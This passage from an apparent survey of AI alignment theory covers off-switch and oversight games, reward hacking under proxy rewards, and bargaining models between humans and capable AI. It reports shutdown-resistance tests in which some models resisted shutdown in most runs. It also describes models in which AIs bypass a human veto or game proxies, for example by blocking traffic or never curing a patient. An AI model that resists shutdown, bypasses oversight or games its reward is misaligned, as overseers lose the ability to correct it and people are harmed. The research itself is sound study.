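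Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. In their game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. Designers also can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

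### Asking again and again

An AI agent may have to decide at every step of its work whether to ask a human. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this with a trained AI whose fixed policy proposes one action at a time. At each step, the AI chooses to "play" (act on its own) or "ask", while the human chooses to "trust" or "oversee".

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
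| AI plays | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| AI asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The human can replace the action or shut the AI down |

The human can't overrule an AI that plays, so safety depends on the AI's willingness to ask. Overman and Bayati's main result applies if the game is a Markov potential game. In such a game, each side's long-run value is the sum of a shared potential P and a term D that its own policy can't affect:

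V_A = P(π_A, π_H) + D_A(π_H)

V_H = P(π_A, π_H) + D_H(π_A)

Suppose the AI gains by switching from asking to playing in one state. D_A depends only on the human's policy, so it stays the same and P rises by the AI's full gain. The human's value changes by that gain plus any change in D_H. Overman and Bayati assume that D_H doesn't fall when the AI asks less often, which they call the ask-burden assumption. Under this assumption, the switch can't make the human worse off.

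These are strong conditions. The ask-burden assumption excludes cases where the human benefits from questions in ways the AI's incentives don't reflect, and oversight matters most in such cases. Identical rewards satisfy both conditions automatically.

A weaker guarantee holds when rewards are only nearly identical. Suppose each side's reward is always within ε of some shared reward. The two sides' rewards then differ by at most 2ε at any step, and their long-run values by at most 2ε(1 + γ + γ² + …), or 2ε/(1 − γ). If a switch from asking to playing doesn't lower the AI's value, then:

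1. The human's value after the switch is at least the AI's value after it, minus 2ε/(1 − γ).
2. The AI's value after the switch is at least its value before.
3. The AI's value before the switch was at least the human's value then, minus 2ε/(1 − γ).

The human therefore loses at most 4ε/(1 − γ) from the switch. The same argument applies to any number of switches taken together, provided that the AI ends up no worse off than it began.

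If rewards run from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.99, the highest possible long-run value is 100. With ε = 0.01, the human can lose at most 4. With ε = 0.25, the bound is 100, so it doesn't rule out losing all of that value.

A bound based on ρ alone can't replace this one. The human and the AI can have a correlation of 0.99 and still disagree greatly in a rare state, while ε has to cover every state. They could also have opposite preferences about tiny differences and agree that nothing else matters, in which case ρ would be −1, but ε would be small and the human would have little to lose.

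Overman and Bayati tested the idea in a gridworld where the AI's fixed route went through lava that was absent during training. The simulated overseer knew nothing about the goal and could only substitute a random safe move. The AI and the overseer learned separately from a shared reward that penalised unsafe moves, questions and oversight. Violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the pair ended up using oversight 28% of the time.

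They also trained two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters, one playing the AI and the other the human, on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The AI asked the human in 99.4% of risky states and 3.9% of safe ones. These results show that two learners can coordinate on when to use oversight. No real people took part, and because both players received the same reward, the results provide little evidence about an AI with different goals.

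### Human error

The off-switch result assumes that the human never makes mistakes. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability q, whatever the hotel is worth to her. When its value ranges from −40 to 60, asking is worth 18 − 26q, so Rob should ask unless she is wrong more than 31% of the time. When it ranges from −10 to 90, asking is worth 40.5 − 41q, so Rob should book without asking if she is wrong more than 1.2% of the time.

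Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. For a robot whose belief about U is normal with mean μ and variance σ², they calculate what it gains by deferring:

gain = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′ is the slope of π. A correction occurs when the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is the benefit from the human's tendency to allow better actions, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The last term is the loss corrections would cause if they came at random.

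If the AI's payoff has the same mean and variance as the human's but a correlation of only ρ with it, the first term is multiplied by ρ. Different goals therefore weaken the AI's incentive to defer in the same way human error does, because both make the human's decision less informative about the AI's payoff.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that if the human makes mistakes, deferring is sometimes the best choice for a robot that is uncertain what the human wants, but never for one that is certain.

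*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a human who gives a robot a series of orders. The human and the robot share a reward that depends on several features of each action, but only the human knows how much each feature matters. The robot can obey every order, or it can use all the orders so far to estimate what the human wants. The paper proves that the best robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, the robot can learn the human's goals from many imperfect orders and correct individual mistakes. In simulations with ten features, the robot became less obedient over time, until it obeyed only when the order was the best action.

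Such a robot is dangerous if its model of the human is wrong. When the model left out features the human cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features was more obedient than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend richer models and a bias towards obedience.

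They also propose that the robot check its own model. It obeys the first ten orders, then calculates how many it would have followed if each had been the first order it received. A robot that uses their preferred method of estimation should have followed nearly all of them. If it would have followed fewer, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In simulations, this check improved the results of robots whose models were missing features without making the others worse.

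This seems a sensible compromise for ordinary orders. It is less convincing for a shutdown command, since the human may need to stop the AI precisely because its model is wrong in a way the check has missed.

### Private information

An AI with exactly the human's goals may also avoid the off switch because it knows something the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI has some code that is meant to delete a human's files. The human knows whether the computer has the old or new version of the operating system, and the AI knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the shared reward for running the code, and the reward for not running it is 0.

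| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. The human says no on the old system, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and yes on the new one, where it is worth 2. If the AI instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the human gives the same answers as before, and the overall average rises from 1 to 1.75. The AI bypasses the human because running old code loses at most 1, while the human's veto would give up a gain of 3 on the old system.

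Garber and colleagues proved that the AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows, and that the AI never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In one example with three operating systems, the AI always defers if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If the human sees the full number, the AI defers on only one of the two kinds of code. The human then has less control but is better off, because the average reward rises from 1 to 1.33.

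If the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, it can always defer. Limited communication may not help. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which giving the AI one more possible message changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing the switch could harm the human even if the AI does it only to increase the reward they share, because a reward function may not capture everything the human cares about. If it doesn't, the reward has a correlation below 1 with the human's full preferences, and bypassing the human removes a chance to catch the difference. Their model has only one round and assumes that getting human feedback doesn't reduce the reward. They leave open how often such cases would arise in practice.

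### Does an AI have to value information?

The off-switch result is closely related to the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average. Neth points out that the theorem applies only to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

An AI might not meet these conditions. Some theories of rational choice give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent that follows one of them may refuse free information because it could be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a real AI would have to approximate it. Neth argues that an AI that sees any chance of updating wrongly will sometimes expect to do better by refusing information.

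A referee suggested that designers could avoid building especially risk-averse AIs. Neth replies that many people are risk-averse and may want an AI that shares their attitude. These objections show that deference isn't guaranteed, but not that it would be rare. If asking is worth 18 and booking 10, Rob can have some doubt about his own reasoning and still have reason to ask, but much less doubt would remove that reason if asking is worth 40.5 and booking 40.

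Neth also grants that nothing in today's language models obviously corresponds to these decision rules, so tests of actual models are useful. Thorstad describes one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

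Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, or by giving a reason for the shutdown. Thorstad concludes that the original test is weak evidence of resistance when the request and its reasons are clear. That seems right, since a model that finishes its task may have misjudged which instruction mattered more to the user. But the tests involved only a few mathematics problems, so they don't show what a model would do when it had more to lose.

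Thorstad also suggests that an AI could prefer to carry on with its task but prefer to stop if someone told it to, just as a dog may want to eat something disgusting and still drop it when asked. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) compares the shutdown command to an emergency stop, whose value doesn't depend on the task. An AI that valued compliance in this way could defer even if it knew its own payoff and had other goals that differed from the human's.

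### How much discretion should the human give?

The human faces a similar choice about when to let the AI decide. Suppose the AI knows U_A, while the human knows only the joint distribution. If given discretion, the AI acts whenever U_A is positive, and the human gets μΦ(μ) + ρφ(μ) on average. This is the earlier expression with the roles reversed, so the thresholds are the same. For actions worth −1 on average, discretion gives the human −0.04 at ρ = 0.5, which is worse than a ban, and 0.03 at ρ = 0.8, which is slightly better.

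Political scientists use the term "ally principle" for the general idea that a principal should give more discretion to an agent whose preferences are closer to the principal's own. Discretion can vary by degree. In the budget game, the best cap on the AI's spending is 1 − b, which falls as the AI's bias b grows.

| Bias b | Correlation ρ | Highest share the AI may spend |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 95% |
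| 0.2 | 0.77 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 50% |

At a bias of 0.5, the AI always wants to spend at least half the budget, so it always spends exactly half, which the human could have decided alone.

The ally principle assumes that the human knows how close the AI's goals are to their own, but an AI that wants more discretion has reason to appear to be an ally. Making the discretion revocable limits the damage if the human misjudges the AI's goals. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, proposes this for personal assistants that work under a standing mandate. Ferreira distinguishes revoking the mandate, which ends the assistant's authority to act for someone, from shutting the assistant down. A customer might have the power to revoke the mandate, and the vendor the power to shut the assistant down. Either power protects the human only if the AI lets them use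 it.

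## Is a high correlation enough when the AI optimises hard?

Suppose an AI can choose among 100 states, and its rewards for them are 1 to 100. The human's rewards are the same, except that the AI's highest-reward state is worth 0 to the human. With all states weighted equally, the correlation ρ is 0.94, but an AI that maximises its reward picks the worst state for the human.

A less thorough AI would do better for the human. Suppose the AI examines n states, drawn at random, and picks the one that gives it the highest reward. Its average reward is 101n/(n + 1). The human's average is lower by n, because the AI examines the bad state with probability n/100 and then chooses it, which gives the human 100 less than the AI.

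| States the AI examines | AI's average reward | Human's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| 2 | 67.3 | 65.3 |
| 9 | 90.9 | 81.9 |
| 50 | 99.0 | 49.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |

The human does best when the AI examines nine states. If it examines more, the AI's reward keeps rising while the human's falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of exams. Marks usually reflect how well students know a subject, but a student under enough pressure may cheat, which raises the mark without adding knowledge.

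In machine learning, the AI's reward is often a proxy, a stand-in that only partly matches what the human wants. Designers choose a proxy because it tracks their goal in the situations they have seen. Optimising hard means searching many options or moving far from ordinary behaviour, and either can take the AI to situations where the proxy is wrong.

### When more optimisation keeps helping

A proxy doesn't have to fail this way. Suppose both rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Then options worth z to the AI are worth ρz to the human on average. If the AI takes its favourite of n options, the human's average reward is ρ times the average maximum of n standard normal draws.

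That maximum averages 2.51 for 100 options and 3.85 for 10,000. At ρ = 0.5, the human gets about 1.25 standard deviations above average with 100 options and 1.9 with 10,000. The chance that the AI's choice is worse for the human than a typical option falls from about 8% to about 1%. The human misses half of the possible gain at this correlation, but harder optimisation never makes them worse off on average.

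So a correlation of 0.5 can be safe under heavy optimisation while one of 0.94 can be disastrous, because the outcome depends on how the two rewards are related among the few options that score highest on the AI's reward.

### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy as the human's reward plus an error, and considers how often the error is extreme. An error has a heavy tail if, as x grows, the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. A normal distribution has a light tail.

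When the human's reward and an independent error add up to a very large total, the likely explanation depends on the tails of their distributions. If both distributions are normal, the reward and the error are probably both fairly large. If the error is heavy-tailed, it alone probably accounts for the total, and the human's reward is probably close to average.

Suppose the human's reward is standard normal and the AI's reward is the human's plus an independent error with variance 3, so their correlation ρ is exactly 0.5. We can then compare a normal error with one that follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has the same variance but a heavy tail.

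| AI's reward for an option | Human's average reward, normal error | Human's average reward, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

The heavy-tailed proxy is the better guide while the required score is low, because most of its errors are small, but it becomes nearly useless at high scores. It also makes high scores much easier to find, with about one option in 900 scoring above 10, compared with about one in 3.5 million when the error is normal. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the human's reward, the human's average reward returns to that of a random option as the required score rises. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the human ends up no worse off than without optimisation.

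The result matters for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. Developers train a reward model on people's judgements and then train the chatbot to score well on it. To limit the damage from errors in the reward model, they usually subtract from the score a penalty for KL divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's output probabilities have moved from the original model's.

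With a heavy-tailed error, this penalty may offer no protection. Suppose the scores follow the t-distribution above. Giving 1% of the probability to outputs that score over 1,000 raises the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15. Giving 0.001% to outputs that score over a million raises the average by the same amount, with a divergence of only 0.0003. The penalty can therefore shrink towards zero for any average score, however high, while the human gains almost nothing. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them.

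If the error has a light tail and is independent of the human's reward, relaxing the penalty instead raises that reward without limit, provided that the reward has no upper bound. Without independence, this can fail. In one of the paper's examples, the error is normal with variance 4 for options whose reward to the human is within one standard deviation of the average, and zero for all others. The proxy is right on average at every level of the human's reward, and ρ is about 0.52. But the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from mediocre options, because only those have errors, so the human's reward never rises more than about one standard deviation above average, however hard the AI optimises.

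Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chatbot looked approximately normal. The researchers also searched for text that would get an extreme score. If a chatbot produced their highest-scoring text 1% of the time, its KL divergence from the original chatbot would be 13.35 and its average score would rise by only about 0.02. This is fairly good evidence that the two models' scores have light tails, though the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts.

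Yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already found that training too hard against a reward model makes a chatbot worse. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happens because errors are not independent of quality, and the features that earn undeserved points also make the text worse. Capping the reward would remove heavy tails but can create a new error. For instance, a stock-trading AI with capped rewards might be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

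### A guarantee for familiar behaviour

Designers who know little about the error can limit how far the AI departs from behaviour they have already seen. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, measure ρ over the states and actions of a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. They say reward hacking occurs when an AI that optimises the proxy gets a lower true reward than the reference policy.

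Let μ₀ be the share of time that the reference policy spends on each state and action, with later steps discounted, and μ the AI's share. The change in behaviour is

χ² = Σ (μ − μ₀)² / μ₀,

which is large when the AI spends much of its time where the reference policy rarely goes. Let Z_H and Z_A be the human's and the AI's rewards, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Their averages under the AI's policy, G_H and G_A, are then the two sides' gains. The bound takes three steps:

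1. The part of the AI's reward that doesn't track the human's is Z_A − ρZ_H. Under the reference policy, it has mean 0 and variance 1 + ρ² − 2ρ² = 1 − ρ².
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change in behaviour of size χ² can raise the average of this part by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²). So G_A − ρG_H ≤ √((1 − ρ²)χ²).
3. Rearranging gives

G_H ≥ (1/ρ) · (G_A − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)).

The human is sure to gain if the AI's gain exceeds the penalty term. When the AI switches from choosing at random among the 100 states to always choosing its favourite, G_A is 1.71 and χ² is 99. Under the bound, the human could lose up to 1.77 standard deviations, and the actual loss is 1.71. Although the correlation is high, the change in behaviour is too large for the bound to guarantee that the human gains.

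The next table shows the bound at ρ = 0.5 when the AI picks its favourite of n options, and compares the bound with what the human would get if the rewards were jointly normal.

| Options | Change in behaviour, √χ² | Gain the bound guarantees | Gain with normal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 7.02 | −7.1 | 1.25 |

With more than five options, a correlation of ρ = 0.5 no longer rules out harm. The bound is a worst case over every possible kind of error, so a negative value doesn't mean we should expect harm.

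Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a sharper version by finding the worst reward function for the human that is consistent with ρ:

G_H ≥ ρG_A − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − G_A²).

For the 100 states, this gives exactly the actual loss of 1.71, so no better guarantee is possible from these quantities alone. Liu and colleagues train AIs to do well against this worst case. Both bounds require the AI to stay within the states and actions that the reference policy sometimes produces. Elsewhere, the correlation does not constrain the human's reward, which could be arbitrarily low.

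The same gap affects rewards learned from data. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a learned reward's average squared error is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, its correlation ρ with the true reward is at least 1 − ε. An accurately learned reward therefore correlates highly with the true reward, but only for behaviour like that in the training data.

### Five simulated tasks

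Laidlaw and colleagues tested the approach in five tasks where each proxy correlated positively with the true reward under a reasonable reference policy. In one task, an AI controls some of the cars where a slip road joins a motorway. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. In normal driving, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. But the AI that optimised speed stopped its car permanently on the slip road, which kept motorway traffic flowing freely while everyone behind the car waited indefinitely.

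The other tasks are setting pandemic lockdown rules, with a proxy that ignores political consequences; giving insulin to a diabetic patient, with a proxy that puts too much weight on the price of insulin; training a chatbot; and watering tomatoes in a gridworld where standing in a sprinkler makes every plant look watered. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, with the traffic and insulin rewards in thousands. Higher values are better.

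| Task | Reference policy | Proxy without penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

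Optimising the proxy without a penalty did worse than the reference policy every time, but adding the χ² penalty led to improvements in all five tasks with the same flawed proxies. Penalising only changes in actions worked less well for insulin, because repeated doses only slightly lower than usual can cause dangerous glucose levels. For chatbots that answer a single prompt, the two ways of measuring behaviour are equivalent, so the only difference is between KL and χ². The χ² penalty grows much faster than the KL penalty when an output was very unlikely under the original model.

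These results are somewhat optimistic, because each figure uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which designers usually couldn't measure. The strength matters, since a χ² penalty a quarter as strong as the best one left the true reward in the traffic task at about −54. Under the theory, the strength should be proportional to √(1 − ρ²), but designers need a good estimate of ρ to set it. Another limitation is that the chatbot's "true" reward came from a larger reward model rather than people's own judgement.

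### The angle between rewards

Karwowski and colleagues use geometry to explain why optimisation often helps at first and then does harm. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are the discounted frequencies with which it takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a shape with flat sides, and each reward function defines a direction in which reward increases. They measure the disagreement between two reward functions as the angle θ between their directions, which is one of the STARC distances, so the cosine of θ acts as a correlation.

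A two-dimensional example shows what can go wrong. Suppose an AI starts with x = 0 and y = 0 and can increase both as long as 2x + y ≤ 2. It values x + y, while the human values only x. The angle between these goals is 45°, and its cosine is about 0.71.

The AI gains fastest by raising x and y equally, which takes it to the boundary at x = y = 2/3. By then the human has gained 2/3. The AI can still gain by moving along the boundary, giving up one unit of x for every two units of y. It ends at x = 0 and y = 2, where the human has lost everything gained earlier.

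When the angle is below 90° and the AI starts away from any boundary, the first stretch of optimisation always helps the human. Further optimisation can harm the human once a boundary forces the AI to change direction. As optimisation continues, each step brings the AI less reward because it is moving less directly towards its own goal, and it is more likely to be moving away from the human's.

This suggests that designers who know the angle is at most θ should stop the AI once its gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the vector R_A. In the example, that threshold is 1. The AI gains about 1.41 per unit before the boundary and 0.45 along it, so designers would stop it at x = y = 2/3, the best point it reaches for this human.

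But a human who values only y also has a goal at 45° to the AI's, so the same proxy could be theirs. This human would get 2 if the AI continued and 2/3 if it stopped. The rule has to protect a human with any goal within that angle, so it gives up gains that the actual human might have had.

Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 tests in small random environments, with proxies that ranged from nearly the true reward to an unrelated one. In 19.3% of the tests, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased. The stopping rule prevented this in every case, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The losses were smaller when the angle between the proxy and the true reward was small. If designers underestimate that angle, the rule is no longer guaranteed to prevent the fall.

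### What the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies incomplete proxies, where a human cares about several attributes of the world but the AI's reward includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on limited resources, so eventually the AI can increase the rewarded attributes only by taking resources from the others.

Their example is a website that recommends content. The human values the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The last two are hard to measure, so the designers reward only ad revenue and engagement quality. Suppose these start at about 3.7 each, diversity and well-being start at 6 each, and none can fall below 0. The human's total is then 19.5. As the AI shifts resources to the two attributes it is rewarded for, the human's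 total rises at first, peaking at 20 when all four are at 5. The AI continues until ad revenue and engagement quality are each about 7.1 and the other two are 0. By then its score has nearly doubled, from 7.5 to 14.1, while the human's total has fallen to 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the AI's optimisation settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. How much the human loses depends on how low that minimum is and whether gains in other attributes can make up for it. If the minimum is low enough and those gains can't compensate indefinitely, the loss can exceed any limit.

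The correlation may be high even if the AI's reward omits something people care about, because an attribute that has hardly varied so far contributes little to it. If the omitted attributes account for 10% of the variance in the human's reward and vary independently of the rest, ρ is √0.9, or about 0.95. An AI could then deplete something that people had always been able to rely on.

The proofs assume an AI that keeps optimising one fixed proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the human can do better by updating the proxy as conditions change, or by giving the AI a reward that refers to the full state of the world. Their results also support penalties for side effects. In the website example, designers who noticed diversity falling could add it to the reward before diversity reached 0.

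### Rewarding the means as well as the end

A proxy can also give credit for steps towards a goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how this can produce the worst possible behaviour even when the error is small. Their example has three states:

- The common state is worth 0. An AI that tries to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and otherwise stays there.
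- The instrumental state is worth −1. The AI can stay there or move on.
- The terminal state is worth a large amount M. The AI then returns to the common state.

Suppose M is 20 and ε is 0.04. The best policy always moves on and earns an average of about 0.70 per step. If the proxy gives the instrumental state +1 and is otherwise correct, the correlation between the two rewards across the three states is 0.996. Under the proxy, moving on earns about 0.78 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 1. The AI therefore stays, and the human gets −1 at every step, the lowest average any policy can produce.

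The error is only a tenth of the terminal reward, but the AI can collect it at every step, and the terminal state is hard to revisit. Potential shaping avoids this problem because it never changes which policy is best.

The bound from *Correlated Proxies* does detect the danger. Staying in the instrumental state raises the AI's reward by only 0.06 standard deviations relative to the best policy, while the penalty term is 0.51. A large change in behaviour for a small gain is a warning sign even when ρ is above 0.99.

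Such errors can come from people's choices. Someone who dislikes vegetables may still pick them over ice cream to be healthy. Standard reward learning assumes that a choice reflects only the rewards in the options shown, not what the person expects to follow from them. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps with the future in mind, this method learns the long-run value of each state and treats it as an immediate reward.

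This appears to have happened in an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues on the video game Montezuma's Revenge. An agent with a learned reward had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung, collecting reward for being about to succeed. Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist that keeps a patient practising short periods without compulsive hand-washing and never moves on to longer ones, because a cured patient would no longer provide reward. The theorem about slight errors covers only the three-state example.

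### Proxy rewards for language models

Language models have the same problem when a rare output gets an undeserved high score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a prompt.

| Answer | Probability before training | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
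| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The correlation between quality and proxy reward is 0.88 when the answers are weighted by these probabilities, but exactly 0 when they are weighted equally. Training changes the weights. With a KL penalty of strength λ, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

| Penalty strength λ | Probability of the third answer | Average quality |
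|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.55 |
| 0.002 | 99.9% | 0.40 |

Moderate training helps because it favours the first answer over the second. As λ falls, the third answer's advantage of 0.02 grows into a factor of e^(0.02/λ), which is 1.5 at λ = 0.05 and about 22,000 at λ = 0.002. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that the effect of proxy errors grows exponentially as the penalty weakens, and uses this result to explain why combining several reward models can reduce reward hacking.

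The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in practice, in which high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training but superficial features dominate once the model produces unfamiliar outputs. In the legal-reasoning experiment of *Better Call Reward* (2026), the proxy rewarded surface features of the answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward and the correlation between the two both stayed near zero. This is clear evidence that a proxy can improve greatly without real progress, though the experiment used a deliberately simple proxy.

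Researchers are also looking for signs of reward hacking in how a model changes during training. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that the direction of the updates to a model's parameters changed much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean ones. Restricting updates to directions seen in clean runs better preserved performance and delayed the use of shortcuts in mathematics problems, though it may not prevent them. The method also needs a clean run for comparison.

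However, not all reward errors do harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) finds that an error's effect depends on the model's starting behaviour and the learning algorithm. An undeserved reward for an output the model almost never produces may have no effect on a short training run. Measures that accounted for these differences typically predicted a chatbot's quality after RLHF better than measures that treated all errors alike.

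### When is a given correlation safe?

The human is safest when the two rewards are close in every state. If they never differ by more than ε, the AI's own best policy gives the human at most 2ε less reward per step than the human's best policy would, however hard the AI optimises. A high ρ can't replace such a bound, as in the oversight game. In the 100-state example, the largest difference is 100, so the bound doesn't rule out any outcome.

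If designers can't check every state, a given ρ is safer when the AI stays close to the behaviour on which they measured ρ. How close it needs to stay depends on ρ. The guarantee in *Correlated Proxies* is positive only if the AI's gain is at least √(1 − ρ²) times √χ².

| Correlation ρ | AI's gain needed per unit of √χ² |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 |
| 0.94 | 0.34 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 |

The gain is at most 1 per unit, so at ρ = 0.5 only very efficient changes pass the test. A higher correlation allows larger departures from familiar behaviour, but there is still a limit unless ρ is exactly 1.

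Harder optimisation can be safe if the errors have light tails and don't depend on the human's reward, but these conditions are difficult to verify. It helps to measure the correlation again among the options the AI ranks highest. In the 100-state example, ρ is 0.94 overall but −0.45 among the AI's top ten states. If the rewards were jointly normal, the correlation among the top options would be lower than the overall correlation but still positive. This test needs someone who can judge the top options correctly. It also has to include the most extreme ones, since the correlation among states 90 to 99 alone is 1.

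## How much alignment is enough as the AI becomes more capable?

An AI that gives some weight to human welfare may still leave people worse off if it needs nothing from them and can do a great deal with the resources they live on. Mohseni's bargaining model can be used to calculate how much weight is enough to prevent this. The baseline is the payoff humans had before AI existed, so a peaceful agreement can still count as a loss.

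### What humans get from an AI that doesn't care about them

Humans and the AI divide one unit of resources, with humans getting a share x and the AI getting the rest. The human payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, s was 1 and humans had everything, so their payoff b_H was 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. AI raises s, so humans need only a smaller share, x_h, to be as well off as before. If s reaches 10, x_h is one tenth.

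The AI's goal output is c(1 − x), where c is its capability, as long as humans get enough to maintain the labour and infrastructure it relies on. If they get less, its output falls to θc(1 − x), where θ is the AI's independence, from 0 if it can do nothing without people to 1 if it doesn't need them. As before, the AI's total payoff weights the human payoff by w, the care weight, and its own goal output by 1 − w.

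Suppose w = 0. If the AI keeps everything and works alone, it gets θc. If it gives humans a share x and they cooperate, it gets c(1 − x), which is better only if x is below 1 − θ. This limit doesn't depend on c, so a more capable AI would share no more or less unless it also became more independent. At θ = 0.95, the AI would give up at most 5% of the resources, which is half of what humans need when x_h is 0.1. Competition between AIs for human partners can raise the human share to at most 1 − θ.

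Humans may also get much less than this limit. In bargaining theory, an agreement has to give each side at least its disagreement point, and nothing ties that point to what the side had before the two met. If talks with an AI fail, humans could lose a fraction δ of their old payoff, through fighting or because the AI outcompetes them for land and energy. The agreement in Mohseni's model maximises

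(human gain)^(1 − p) × (AI gain)^p,

where each gain is relative to the disagreement point and p is the AI's bargaining power. The next table applies this formula to an AI that depends on humans completely (θ = 0), with s = 10 and δ = 0.5. Humans need 5% of the resources to keep working.

| AI's bargaining power p | Human share | Human payoff (0.63 before AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 11% | 0.66 |
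| 0.95 | 8% | 0.54 |
| Close to 1 | 5% | 0.39 |

Even an AI that can do nothing without people may leave them worse off than before if it can hold out longer or commit more firmly than they can.

The AI's dependence on people protects only those it can't replace. If several identical groups can supply what it needs, they undercut one another until the winner gets only its disagreement payoff. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls the AI's computing and supply chain. This elite stays above its old payoff without any care from the AI until θ passes 0.92. The rest of the population needs a care weight of 0.81 when θ is 0.5, because Mohseni assumes it has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict.

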